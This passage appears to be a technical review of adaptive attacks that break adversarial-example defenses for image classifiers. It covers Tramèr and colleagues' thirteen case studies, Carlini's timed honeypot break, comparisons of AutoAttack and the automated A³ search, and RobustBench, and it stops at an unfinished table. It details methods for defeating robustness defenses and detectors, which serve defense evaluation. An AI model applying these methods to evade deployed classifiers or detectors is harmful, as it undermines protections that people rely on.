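In each layer of the network, this defense keeps only the largest activations (the top tenth in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps. The designers masked the gradient on purpose. They assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than attacks that only query the model. Their main test without gradients was to compute adversarial examples on a separately trained copy and try them on the original, an attack that usually works poorly.

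Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's margin along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient at any point describes only the stretch around it, not the jumps.

Their solution was to follow the average trend over a whole neighborhood. Let δ be random noise with standard deviation σ = 8/255 in each pixel. The loss averaged over that noise has a smooth gradient, and the attacker can estimate it from loss values alone:

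$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta[L(x+\delta)]=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)\big)\,\delta\Big].$$

If the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, that pair of points pulls the estimate toward δ. Averaging many pairs cancels the individual jumps and leaves the direction in which the loss tends to rise. (The full paper prints a formula that averages ordinary gradients at the noisy points, but its text and the conference version by Tramèr and colleagues both describe differences between loss values. An average of ordinary gradients would miss the jumps.)

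The attack used 20,000 noisy images for each of its 100 steps, or two million evaluations of the model per image. That is 400 times the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows Square Attack. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for a normally trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one. The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding the defense destroyed nearly all of its robustness.

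### ME-Net

ME-Net deletes randomly chosen pixels from an image, reconstructs the image from the rest, and classifies the reconstruction. Athalye and colleagues had already broken similar defenses, but ME-Net's designers had evaluated theirs thoroughly, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know why attacks like the earlier ones had failed against ME-Net.

The main published attack was PGD with BPDA, using the identity function in place of the whole preprocessing step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced it and measured accuracies of 35% for the standard model and 50% for the adversarially trained one, in line with the paper. The designers had restarted the attack several times to cope with the randomness, but restarts don't help much here because each step still follows a gradient from a single random choice of pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 choices at every step reduced accuracy to 15%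 and 32%.

They then investigated why the standard model still kept 15% accuracy. BPDA assumes that the preprocessing returns something close to the original image, but the reconstruction looked much more like the image with its pixels missing. So they used BPDA only for the reconstruction and computed exact gradients through the deletion, which made the attack slightly worse. While looking for bugs in their attack, they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier somewhat robust by itself, so a better attack on the full defense was unlikely to gain much more.

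### Turning a weakness into a strength

Hu and colleagues proposed this detector in 2019. It accepts an image only if the image passes two tests:

1. Adding random noise barely changes the model's output.
2. A gradient attack can change the model's answer within a set number of steps.

The second test relies on attacks succeeding quickly on clean images. An adversarial image close to the boundary between classes tends to fail the noise test, and one far beyond it tends to fail the step test.

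Hu and colleagues had attacked their own detector with a loss made of four terms, one to fool the classifier and three to satisfy the two tests. Only the first term had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimizer could improve all four at once. They also noticed that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss, when the gap is usually a few points at most. They found the cause in the code, where the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function. The size of each step therefore depended on the gradient, which for cross-entropy can range from about 1 down to 0.00001 or less. When the model was confident, the gradients were tiny and the attack barely changed the input. The detector used the same steps to run its second test, so the omission probably weakened the defense too.

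The new attack did not need a combined loss. It first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to produce an image x′ that the model misclassified with high confidence. This image passes the noise test but lies too far from the boundary to pass the step test. The attack then searched the line between the clean image and x′,

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,$$

for a point that passes both. If a point resists noise but lies too far from the boundary, the search moves toward the clean image. If it lies close to the boundary but does not resist noise, the search moves back toward x′. If it fails both tests, the search starts again with a new x′. (The paper's description of the updates has the two directions swapped.)

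Tramèr and colleagues first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This search took several minutes per image because the detector runs its own attack every time, and it still missed some solutions with α below 0.0001. A binary search reaches values that small in 14 halvings. The ε limit permits such a small change, but an ordinary image file with 256 levels per color could not store it. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

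### Which changes a parameter search could have made

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues observed that many of the breaks came from tuning PGD, and asked how many of the thirteen defenses required a careful adaptive attack. One test is whether a program could have found each change by trying different settings and combining existing attacks and losses. It plausibly could have for five of the defenses.

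Ensemble diversity is the clearest case of a defense that an automated search could have broken. Averaging gradients was enough to break ME-Net, and a known method of estimating gradients from queries broke k-winners-take-all. Whether a search could have run these last two attacks depends on its budget, though. A program limited to a few thousand queries per image could not have run the attack that broke k-winners-take-all.

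Mixup inference blends each input with 15 other images, giving the input a weight of 60%, and averages the model's scores. The designers had run several ordinary attacks and averaged the finished adversarial images, which helps little when none of the attacks works. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each of 50 PGD steps. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

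An automated search might have broken The Odds Are Odd, a detector that measures how much random noise shifts the class scores. It catches images from PGD because the model is too confident about them, and images from attacks that seek the smallest change because they lie too close to a boundary. The designers had tried PGD with EOT, which makes the misclassification survive noise but leaves the excess confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead used logit matching, a technique from 2016. The detector caught 17% of attacks that used this loss alone and 0% when they added EOT. A search that tried every known loss with and without EOT could have found this combination if its library had included logit matching.

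For three other defenses, the experts rewrote part of the code and then ran a standard attack:

- **Error-correcting codes.** This defense gives each of several networks a different yes-or-no task and reads the class from the pattern of answers. The code passed each answer through a sigmoid function, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack then took another logarithm, a chain that is numerically very unstable. Removing the sigmoid and one logarithm, and using the hinge loss, brought accuracy below 20%. Aiming at each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts, brought it below 5%.
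- **EMPIR.** Three networks with different numerical precision vote on the answer. A vote can give an unstable gradient, so the experts averaged the networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD. The average is not a consistent loss, since two networks are enough to win a vote, but it worked anyway.
- **Robust sparse Fourier transform.** This defense compresses each image by keeping only its strongest frequency components. The designers had tested only adversarial examples computed on the undefended classifier. The experts rewrote the compression in software that computes gradients automatically and ran an existing attack on the whole system. They had doubted the claimed robustness to 55 changed pixels from the start, because changing 25 can be enough to alter which digit a person sees.

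The last five required a new objective or, in the case of Hu and colleagues' detector, a new procedure.

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes training a network to place each image's features near a fixed target vector for its class. The network then assigns an image to the class with the nearest target. The standard attack turned the distances into class scores, with the highest near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy had almost no gradient. Dividing the scores by a constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The experts then dropped the scores and minimized the distance to each wrong class's target, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

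The generative classifier of Li and colleagues reconstructs the image under each label and scores the label with four terms. Li and colleagues had attacked the classifier and its detector together and found that evading the detector made the classifier harder to fool. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both datasets, before they had tried to evade the detector. They later found a simpler attack for CIFAR-10, where the defense runs on features from a standard network. Matching those features to those of a clean image from another class defeated the classifier and the detector every time.

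For asymmetrical adversarial training, they corrected an objective that wasted effort. One version of this defense has an ordinary classifier and one detector per class, and it consults only the detector for the class that the classifier picks. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors, which need not belong to the class the classifier had picked. The new attack chose a target class t in advance and maximized

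$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x')<\kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad m_t(x')=z_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x'),$$

where $z_i$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, $h_t$ is the score of the detector for class $t$, and κ is a small safety margin. The attack pushes the classifier just far enough to answer t, then spends the rest of the permitted change on the one detector that matters. Trying all nine targets reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

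The temporal dependency defense transcribes the first part of a speech recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcription. Its designers had tried nearly the right attack, with one loss term for the full recording and one for the first part. Tramèr and colleagues were sure this attack contained a mistake, because it sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, when an attacker could simply have drowned out the original speech. The designers had not released the attack's code, and the mistake was never identified. In the new version, the target for the first part is the opening of the target phrase. If it were the opening of the system's current transcription, the two loss terms would conflict until the attack was nearly finished.

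The groups are not strictly separate. A tool that can delete layers might have found the fix for error-correcting codes by chance. Tramèr and colleagues also leave open whether PGD with the ordinary margin loss would have broken the cross-entropy defense. If so, a parameter search might have been enough there too.

### Where the manual attacks stopped

The experts left three defenses with more than 10% accuracy. They stopped working on ME-Net because of the bare classifier's 10% floor. Their best attack also left a version of ME-Net with a different reconstruction method at 13%, but they did not refine it because each reconstruction took about a second. For Mixup inference, they stopped because they had nearly reached the accuracy of the undefended network, and more restarts or steps would have taken a lot of computation.

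Asymmetrical adversarial training kept 11% accuracy under attack in one version and 37% in the other. Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were close to the defense's true robustness. The defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking. When its designers maximized a detector's score without limiting the perturbation, the resulting image looked like a real object of the detector's class, as it does with other robust models. Doubling the number of attack steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

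The digit version of the generative classifier misclassified clean images in 5% to 10% of runs because of its randomness, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same unaltered image until the model got it wrong. Each adversarial image fooled the model about 90% of the time. When the experts fixed the random seed, their attack succeeded every time.

The experts wanted to show that the original evaluations had overstated robustness, not to reduce accuracy to 0%, and they accepted that some of the ideas might still help in another form. This affects any later comparison with automated tools. For example, a tool that reduces Mixup inference's accuracy below 43.9% has beaten an attack that the experts knew they could probably improve but chose not to.

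### The time it takes: the honeypot defense

The thirteen case reports do not include how long each attack took, but Carlini timed a similar attack later that year, on a detector by Shan and colleagues. Their method plants a "honeypot" in the network during training. The honeypot is a pattern that reliably causes misclassification when added to an image. Ordinary attacks tend to exploit this weakness and produce images with internal activations like those of the planted pattern, so the detector rejects any image whose activations are too similar.

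Shan and colleagues reported that their honeypot defense detected existing attacks with an AUC of at least 0.97. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first maximized the classifier's loss minus λ times the similarity score. He tuned λ by hand and found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large, and 8 worked. This attack reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

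A fixed λ always risks spending too much of the permitted change on one goal. Carlini's second attack therefore switched between them. While the model misclassified the image, each step worked only on evading the detector. Otherwise, each step worked on fooling the classifier, but without undoing the progress against the detector. If $g_x$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss and $g_d$ the gradient of the similarity score, the second kind of step follows

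$$g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d,$$

which is the part of $g_x$ that leaves the similarity unchanged to first order. (Carlini's printed formula divides by ‖g_x‖‖g_d‖ instead, which has this property only when the two gradients have the same length.) The AUC fell to 0.02, and the detector caught no attacks even with a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images.

The whole session took about two and a half hours from the moment he opened the code. Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, gives this timeline:

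| Minutes | Work | AUC at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–26 | Set up the code | – |
| 26–59 | Write standard PGD and reproduce the published result | As published |
| 59–74 | Tune and slightly modify the loss | 0.40 |
| 74–116 | Design the switching attack | 0.25 |
| 116–142 | Adjust settings and run it for longer | 0.017 |

Preparation and checking took about 40% of the time, and fifteen minutes later the detector was doing worse than chance. Carlini says this was not unusually fast and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses took about as long. A³'s search on its first test model took 88 minutes, which is not much shorter, although it used a machine's time rather than an expert's. The recording leaves out the time Carlini spent reading the paper, and he drew on years of practice in the choices he made while recording. Shan and colleagues have since added randomness and extra layers to the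 defense to block this attack, and Carlini did not test the new version.

In his comments on the recording, Carlini writes that breaking defenses is "often a purely mechanical process without much deep thought required", although earlier that year he had co-authored a paper claiming that nobody could automate it.

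## Direct comparisons on the same defenses

Tramèr and colleagues compared their results on the thirteen defenses with those of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had run on four of them. On two of the four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-crafted attacks broke the defense completely. Tramèr and colleagues offered this as evidence that no automated tool can evaluate defenses comprehensively. They did not name the four defenses, but Croce and Hein's published results show that they were k-winners-take-all, the cross-entropy defense, ensemble diversity and ME-Net.

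### The four defenses that AutoAttack and the experts both attacked

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The designers' figures are those Croce and Hein quote for the same ε they tested.

| Defense | Designers' figure | AutoAttack | Manual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 18.50% (ε = 0.031) | 0.16% (ε = 8/255) |
| Cross-entropy defense | 31.4% | 0.00% (ε = 8/255) | Under 0.5% (ε = 0.031) |
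| Cross-entropy defense with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% (ε = 8/255) | – |
| Ensemble diversity | 30.4% | 0.00% (ε = 0.02) | 0% (ε = 0.01) |
| Ensemble diversity with adversarial training | 34.0% | 1.02% (ε = 0.02) | – |
| ME-Net | 40.8% | 18.2% (ε = 8/255) | 15% (ε = 8/255) |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% (ε = 8/255) | 32% (ε = 8/255) |

AutoAttack fell far short of the experts only on k-winners-take-all. Even that comparison is inexact, because AutoAttack was run on a DenseNet-121 and the experts attacked a ResNet-18. Some of the shortfall also came from AutoAttack's fixed budget, since a longer run of Square Attack had reached 8.0%.

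The other partial success is harder to identify. One candidate is ME-Net, but Tramèr and colleagues did not break it completely, and AutoAttack did better than they did on the adversarially trained version. Another is the adversarially trained version of the cross-entropy defense, which kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Tramèr and colleagues report no attack of their own on it. They may have been citing an earlier version of AutoAttack. The introduction to Croce and Hein's paper still mentions five restarts for each gradient attack, while the ensemble described later in the paper runs each one once.

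AutoAttack cut the ensemble diversity defense's accuracy to 0%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Croce and Hein allowed changes twice as large as the experts did. At the experts' limit of ε = 0.01, their PGD attack still left 7% accuracy after three runs on each image. They reached 0% only by also using B&B, an attack that AutoAttack does not include. The published figures don't show whether AutoAttack would also have reached 0% at that limit.

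On the adversarially trained ME-Net, AutoAttack lowered accuracy 5.7 points further than the experts' attack did. Its two versions of APGD, run alone, left accuracy at 30.1% and 31.9%, close to the experts' 32%. The lead came from pooling the two, so that an attack on an image counted as successful if either version succeeded. The experts could have pooled several attacks too, but they ran only one kind. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 1,000 images, which gives their figure a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. Both teams got their models from ME-Net's designers.

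On the four defenses that both attacked, the experts' attacks were clearly stronger than AutoAttack on one and about as strong on the other three. An attack can also discredit a defense's claim by succeeding only partially. In six of the seven rows, AutoAttack cut the designers' figure by at least half without being adapted to the particular defense.

### A³ on 24 defenses

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defense, so its shortfall on k-winners-take-all is weak evidence about tools that search. In a larger test of a searched attack, Yao and colleagues ran A³ and AutoAttack on 24 models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 4/255 on nine of the models, and by up to 8/255 or slightly less on the other fifteen. Five of the models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Yao and colleagues ran all the experiments on a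 single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

Yao and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses where it applied and the standard version elsewhere. For models that make random choices, they classified each attacked image ten times and averaged the results. They also added BPDA to AutoAttack, because its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on the five models with non-differentiable components. The comparison on those five therefore used a stronger AutoAttack than the downloadable one, and A³'s lead over the unmodified tool would probably have been larger.

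"Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses" reports that A³ found between 3.0 and 50.8 points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 models and did about as well on the other 14. Those figures depend on two reruns for which the researchers changed the settings by hand. For one version of k-winners-take-all, they raised the time limit from 1 second per image to 30. For the detector of Stutz and colleagues, they let A³ build a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. With the default settings, A³ gained at least 3 points on nine models, and its largest gain was 38.1 points.

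On the 14 models with similar results, A³ ranged from 0.68 points better than AutoAttack to 0.37 points worse. Five of these models left little room for improvement, because AutoAttack had already reduced their accuracy to about 5% or less. Most of the others were adversarially trained. Many of the differences are smaller than A³'s variation between runs. On one of the leaderboard models, for example, AutoAttack left 60.04% accuracy, while three runs of A³ left 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%. The main comparison uses the 60.01% run, which makes A³ look 0.03 points better.

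The gains were concentrated in defenses that hide their gradients, make random choices or reject suspicious inputs:

| Type | Defense | ε | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gradients | JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 4/255 | 0.59% | 0.11% |
| | The same two layers on an adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 60.72% | 60.04% |
| | The same two layers on an energy-based classifier | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% |
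| | k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56%; 17.70% with more time |
| | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% |
| Random choices | Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| | Random rotation on an adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| | Random rotation on an energy-based classifier | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% |
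| Detectors | Detector network | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% |
| | Hu and colleagues' detector | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% |
| | Stutz and colleagues' detector | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54%; 26.87% with eight attacks |
| Adversarial training | Five leaderboard models | 8/255 | 57.14–62.80% | 57.16–62.79% |

An energy-based classifier is a network trained to model what images look like as well as to label them.

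Yao and colleagues tested two of the underlying networks both with and without JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid. AutoAttack left the energy-based classifier at 5.15% without these layers and 15.27% with them. AutoAttack's figures alone would suggest that the layers added ten points of robustness. A³ left the classifier at 5.16% without the layers and 5.24% with them, so the apparent protection was gradient masking. A³'s results on the adversarially trained network were also almost identical, at 60.04% without the layers and 60.01% with them. The automated search showed that AutoAttack had overstated the robustness of these combinations, and no expert had to attack them by hand.

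Yao and colleagues built the random-rotation models similarly, rotating each input by a random angle before the same two networks classified it. The adversarially trained network fell from 60.01% without rotation to 41.99% with it, so rotation seems to have done harm. The energy-based classifier rose from 5.16% to 13.45%. Either rotation gives this network some real protection or A³ missed a stronger attack, and without a manual result we can't tell which.

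Compute also explains some of A³'s lead on the rotation models. Its final attacks took 1.8 times as long as AutoAttack on one and 3.3 times as long on the other, without counting the search. Yao and colleagues credit costlier settings along with different attacks and losses. The lower figures are still better estimates of robustness, but they are weaker evidence that the search designed better attacks. (The text of the paper also lists k-winners-take-all among the randomized defenses, although it makes no random choices. The appendix correctly describes the input-transformation defense as randomized.)

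For the detectors, A³ selected attacks that AutoAttack does not include. The most effective one against the detector network was an untargeted version of FAB, whereas AutoAttack uses only the targeted version.

### Three comparisons between A³ and manual attacks

Yao and colleagues used three defenses that already had hand-designed attacks to test whether A³ could match an expert, since beating AutoAttack does not show this. In each case, the manual attack was outside A³'s search space.

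Tramèr and colleagues had broken the k-winners-take-all defense by estimating gradients from queries. A³'s library contains an attack of that kind, NES, so Yao and colleagues had to remove it before running the search on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 5.40% and A³ reduced it to 2.31%, while the published result for the manual attack was 0.16%.

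In place of the removed attack, A³ found a combination of three runs of Square Attack with different losses. Like the removed attack, Square Attack uses queries instead of gradients, and AutoAttack already includes it. The test removed only the winning attack, so A³ could still use another from the same family. A harder test would have removed every attack that doesn't use the model's gradients.

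A³ cannot build the line search that experts used against Hu and colleagues' detector, so it found PGD with the L1 loss instead. Robust accuracy was 6.25% under AutoAttack, 3.07% under A³'s attack, and 0% under the manual attack. The detector rejects images that the model classifies too confidently. Yao and colleagues attribute A³'s success to its attack being too weak to produce overconfident predictions. This supports their decision to keep old, weak attacks in the library, since a person looking for the strongest possible attack would probably not have started with one of them.

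A³ did best against the detector that Stutz and colleagues built with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a network to be unsure about adversarial examples so that it can reject them. Stutz and colleagues had also designed an attack on this defense that maximizes the model's confidence in a wrong class and backtracks when a step does not help. Their attack left the detector with 36.9% robust accuracy, or 31.6% when combined with attacks that use only queries. AutoAttack left 77.64%. A³ left 39.54% with its usual three attacks and 26.87% when Yao and colleagues allowed it eight.

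One of A³'s attacks on this detector combined APGD with the hinge loss, computed on probabilities. This loss rewards making a wrong class much more probable than the true class, so the attack has nearly the same goal as the one by Stutz and colleagues. Yao and colleagues say that Square Attack complements APGD here, but in their list of the attacks A³ selected, two versions of Square Attack come first and APGD is third. Because the search is greedy, the first attack listed is the one that did best on the sampled images. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changing the loss for Square Attack, an attack that AutoAttack already included.

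The three comparisons start from very different AutoAttack results, so it helps to calculate how much of the gap between AutoAttack and the manual attack A³ closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\mathrm{RA}_{\text{AutoAttack}}-\mathrm{RA}_{A^3}}{\mathrm{RA}_{\text{AutoAttack}}-\mathrm{RA}_{\text{manual}}}.$$

A share of 0% means A³ did no better than AutoAttack, and 100% means it matched the manual attack. For k-winners-take-all, the share is (5.40 − 2.31)/(5.40 − 0.16) = 3.09/5.24, or 59%.

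| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Manual attack | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% | 59% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% | 51% |
| Stutz and colleagues' detector, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% | 83% |
| Stutz and colleagues' detector, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% | 110% |

A³ beat the manual attack only on the defense by Stutz and colleagues, where the manual attack came from the defense's own designers. These designers had tested their defense unusually thoroughly. But in the 2020 study, independent experts weakened all thirteen defenses more than the designers had reported, so a designer's own attack is usually easier to beat than an independent expert's.

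A person also chose to increase the number of attacks from three to eight. With its default settings, A³ would have overstated this model's robustness by 7.9 points relative to the manual attack, and by 12.7 points relative to its own longer run. The five additional attacks lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points each on average, so 26.87% may not be the lowest figure A³ could reach.

The shares for the two smaller gaps are imprecise. Yao and colleagues repeated the search three times on the first fourteen models, which include none of the models in these three comparisons. On the repeated models with hidden gradients or random choices, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points. A change of that size would move the share for k-winners-take-all from 59% to about 49% or 69%.

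For the defense by Stutz and colleagues, the baseline is the bigger problem. Tramèr and colleagues had already pointed out that AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to defenses that detect adversarial examples. AutoAttack's 77.64% therefore mostly reflects its use on a kind of defense it wasn't designed for. If a simple adaptation had brought AutoAttack to 50%, A³'s three attacks would have closed 57% of the gap instead of 83%, with no change in A³'s own result.

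### Whether both sides attacked the same model

Yao and colleagues mark only one of the three models, the detector by Stutz and colleagues, as coming from the defense's designers. They do not say in the paper or its appendix where their versions of k-winners-take-all and Hu and colleagues' detector came from, and they may have retrained both. The manual results of 0.16% and 0% come from experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, so the manual and automated attacks probably targeted different networks in both cases where the expert did better.

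We can use AutoAttack to gauge how much this matters, because Croce and Hein ran it on several of the same defenses as Yao and colleagues did. If the models match, the AutoAttack results should match too.

| Defense | AutoAttack in Croce and Hein | AutoAttack in Yao and colleagues | Model marked as the designers' by Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 59.53% | 59.53% | Yes |
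| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 36.64% | 36.74% | Yes |
| Randomized ensemble of ResNets | 45.56% | 50.84% | No |
| Energy-based classifier | 6.36–9.92%, depending on version | 5.15% | No |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 18.50% | 5.40% | No |

For the two models that came from the designers, the results agree to within 0.1 points. For the others, they differ by between 1 and 13 points. Croce and Hein used a modified AutoAttack on randomized defenses, which may explain some of the difference for the randomized ensemble and the energy-based classifier. This does not apply to k-winners-take-all, where the 13-point difference is between results on two different networks at almost the same ε.

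A³ finished only 2.15 points behind the manual attack on k-winners-take-all. A change of network can easily produce a difference of that size, so this comparison cannot show whether A³'s attack was weaker. The experts' lead is more believable for Hu and colleagues' detector, because the manual attack exploits a weakness in the detector's two tests that retraining the underlying network would not remove. The perturbation limits may also differ. Yao and colleagues used 8/255, while Tramèr and colleagues kept to the original threat model, which included experiments at ε = 0.1, more than three times as large. This difference may not matter much, because some of the successful images lay less than a ten-thousandth of the way from the clean image to the attacked one.

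Both teams released their code, so someone could run A³ on the networks that the experts attacked, and the experts' attacks on the networks that A³ attacked. That would remove most of this uncertainty.

Yao and colleagues also tested ensemble diversity but did not compare their result with the manual attack. At ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, AutoAttack left 4.14% robust accuracy and A³ left 3.94%. The manual attack had reached 0% at ε = 0.01. Any adversarial image within 0.01 of the original is also within 0.0157, so the manual attack would have left 0% here too if the model was the same. In that case, A³ would have closed only 5% of the gap between AutoAttack and the manual attack.

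However, the models probably differ. The appendix to the A³ paper lists JPEG compression, a reverse sigmoid, random rotation and thermometer encoding among the components that the search replaced or removed in this model. None of these is part of ensemble diversity, so either the entry is mislabeled or Yao and colleagues had combined the ensemble with other defenses. Either way, the 5% is not comparable with the shares for the other three defenses.

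### The version of k-winners-take-all that A³ missed

Yao and colleagues attacked adversarially trained k-winners-take-all at two perturbation limits, with very different results. At ε = 8/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 5.40%, leaving little room for A³ to lower it further. At ε = 4/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 64.91%, and A³ with its default time limit reduced it to 63.56%. A smaller ε should give higher accuracy, but a difference of nearly 60 points suggests that the two tests also used separately trained networks.

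With the 30-second limit, A³ selected NES and accuracy fell to 17.70%, so at least 45.86 of the 63.56 points had been an artifact of a weak attack. There is no manual result at 4/255, but the NES result can substitute for one because the experts had used the same kind of attack. A³ with its default settings therefore closed 1.35 of the 47.21 points between 64.91% and 17.70%, or less than 3% of the gap. At 8/255 it closed 59%, even though it ran without NES there.

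A³'s library already contained the successful attack, but the limit of 1 second per image was too short for the search to use it. With a longer limit, the search took 26 hours and the final attack another 38, while AutoAttack took 157 minutes. Even then, A³'s version of NES can make at most 320,000 model evaluations per image (80 steps of 4,000 samples), less than a sixth of the two million that Tramèr and colleagues used. They had concluded from a plot of the model's output that a large number of queries would be worthwhile. A³ has no step for making that judgment, so a person had to raise the time limit.

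## Leaderboard evidence from adversarially trained models

On five adversarially trained models, the A³ search barely improved on AutoAttack. Other researchers have run several more attacks on such models, often with the same weights, so attacks are easier to compare here than on most defenses.

### Why attacks tend to agree on these models

Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it, changes only how a network learns. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

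$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|x'-x_n\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y_n\big).$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by running a few steps of PGD against the current network for each batch of images. The program then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly and repeats the attack on the updated network with the next batch.

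An adversarially trained network has no gradient-blocking preprocessing step to approximate with BPDA, no randomness to average over and no detector to evade, so an expert has little to try beyond better optimization. However, if the attack used in training is too weak, training can lower the loss by making the network's gradient misleading instead of making the network robust.

In Croce and Hein's tests on the network of Madry and colleagues, different attacks left nearly the same accuracy. APGD left 44.75% with cross-entropy and 44.28% with the targeted DLR loss, FAB left 44.75%, and the whole ensemble left 44.04%. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models they tested at ε = 8/255, targeted APGD alone came within 0.24 points of the full ensemble.

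Different attacks can give similar results and still all miss the same adversarial examples. A mathematical proof of robustness gives a lower bound on accuracy under any allowed attack, and two small networks have such a proof. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. For a digit classifier, Croce and Hein report 93.96% under attack and a proven 93.32%. No attack could lower either figure by more than 0.64 points. However, the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so its result is weak evidence about the large networks at the top of the leaderboard.

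### AutoAttack's first large test

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It reduced accuracy below the designers' published figure for 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers. For the other one, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which the designers had obtained using a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. Accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 models, and more than 30 points below it for 8 of those.

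Most losses were smaller. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, 14 lost between 2 and 6 points. Some designers had tested on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein retrained some models themselves, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The 13 defenses with large losses include k-winners-take-all and both versions of the cross-entropy defense. The table shows eight others, with Madry and colleagues' network for comparison.

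| Defense | Published | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
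| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.26% |
| Digit classifier of Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% |

Five of the eight are variants of adversarial training that generate or label their training examples differently. On these five, APGD with cross-entropy came within 4 points of the published figure, so a better optimizer with the usual loss would not have exposed the problem. Targeted DLR alone lowered accuracy by another 20 to 40 points. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee usable gradients, but a fixed attack with a second loss could find these failures.

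All of these comparisons are with the designers' own attacks, not with those of independent experts.

### The two columns of RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) describe a leaderboard that evaluates every model with AutoAttack. They worried that designers would adapt their defenses to that one test, so they also invited outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. For each model, the site lists the robust accuracy under AutoAttack beside the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest on record.

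In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table for ε = 8/255 had 98 defended models. These were the top five:

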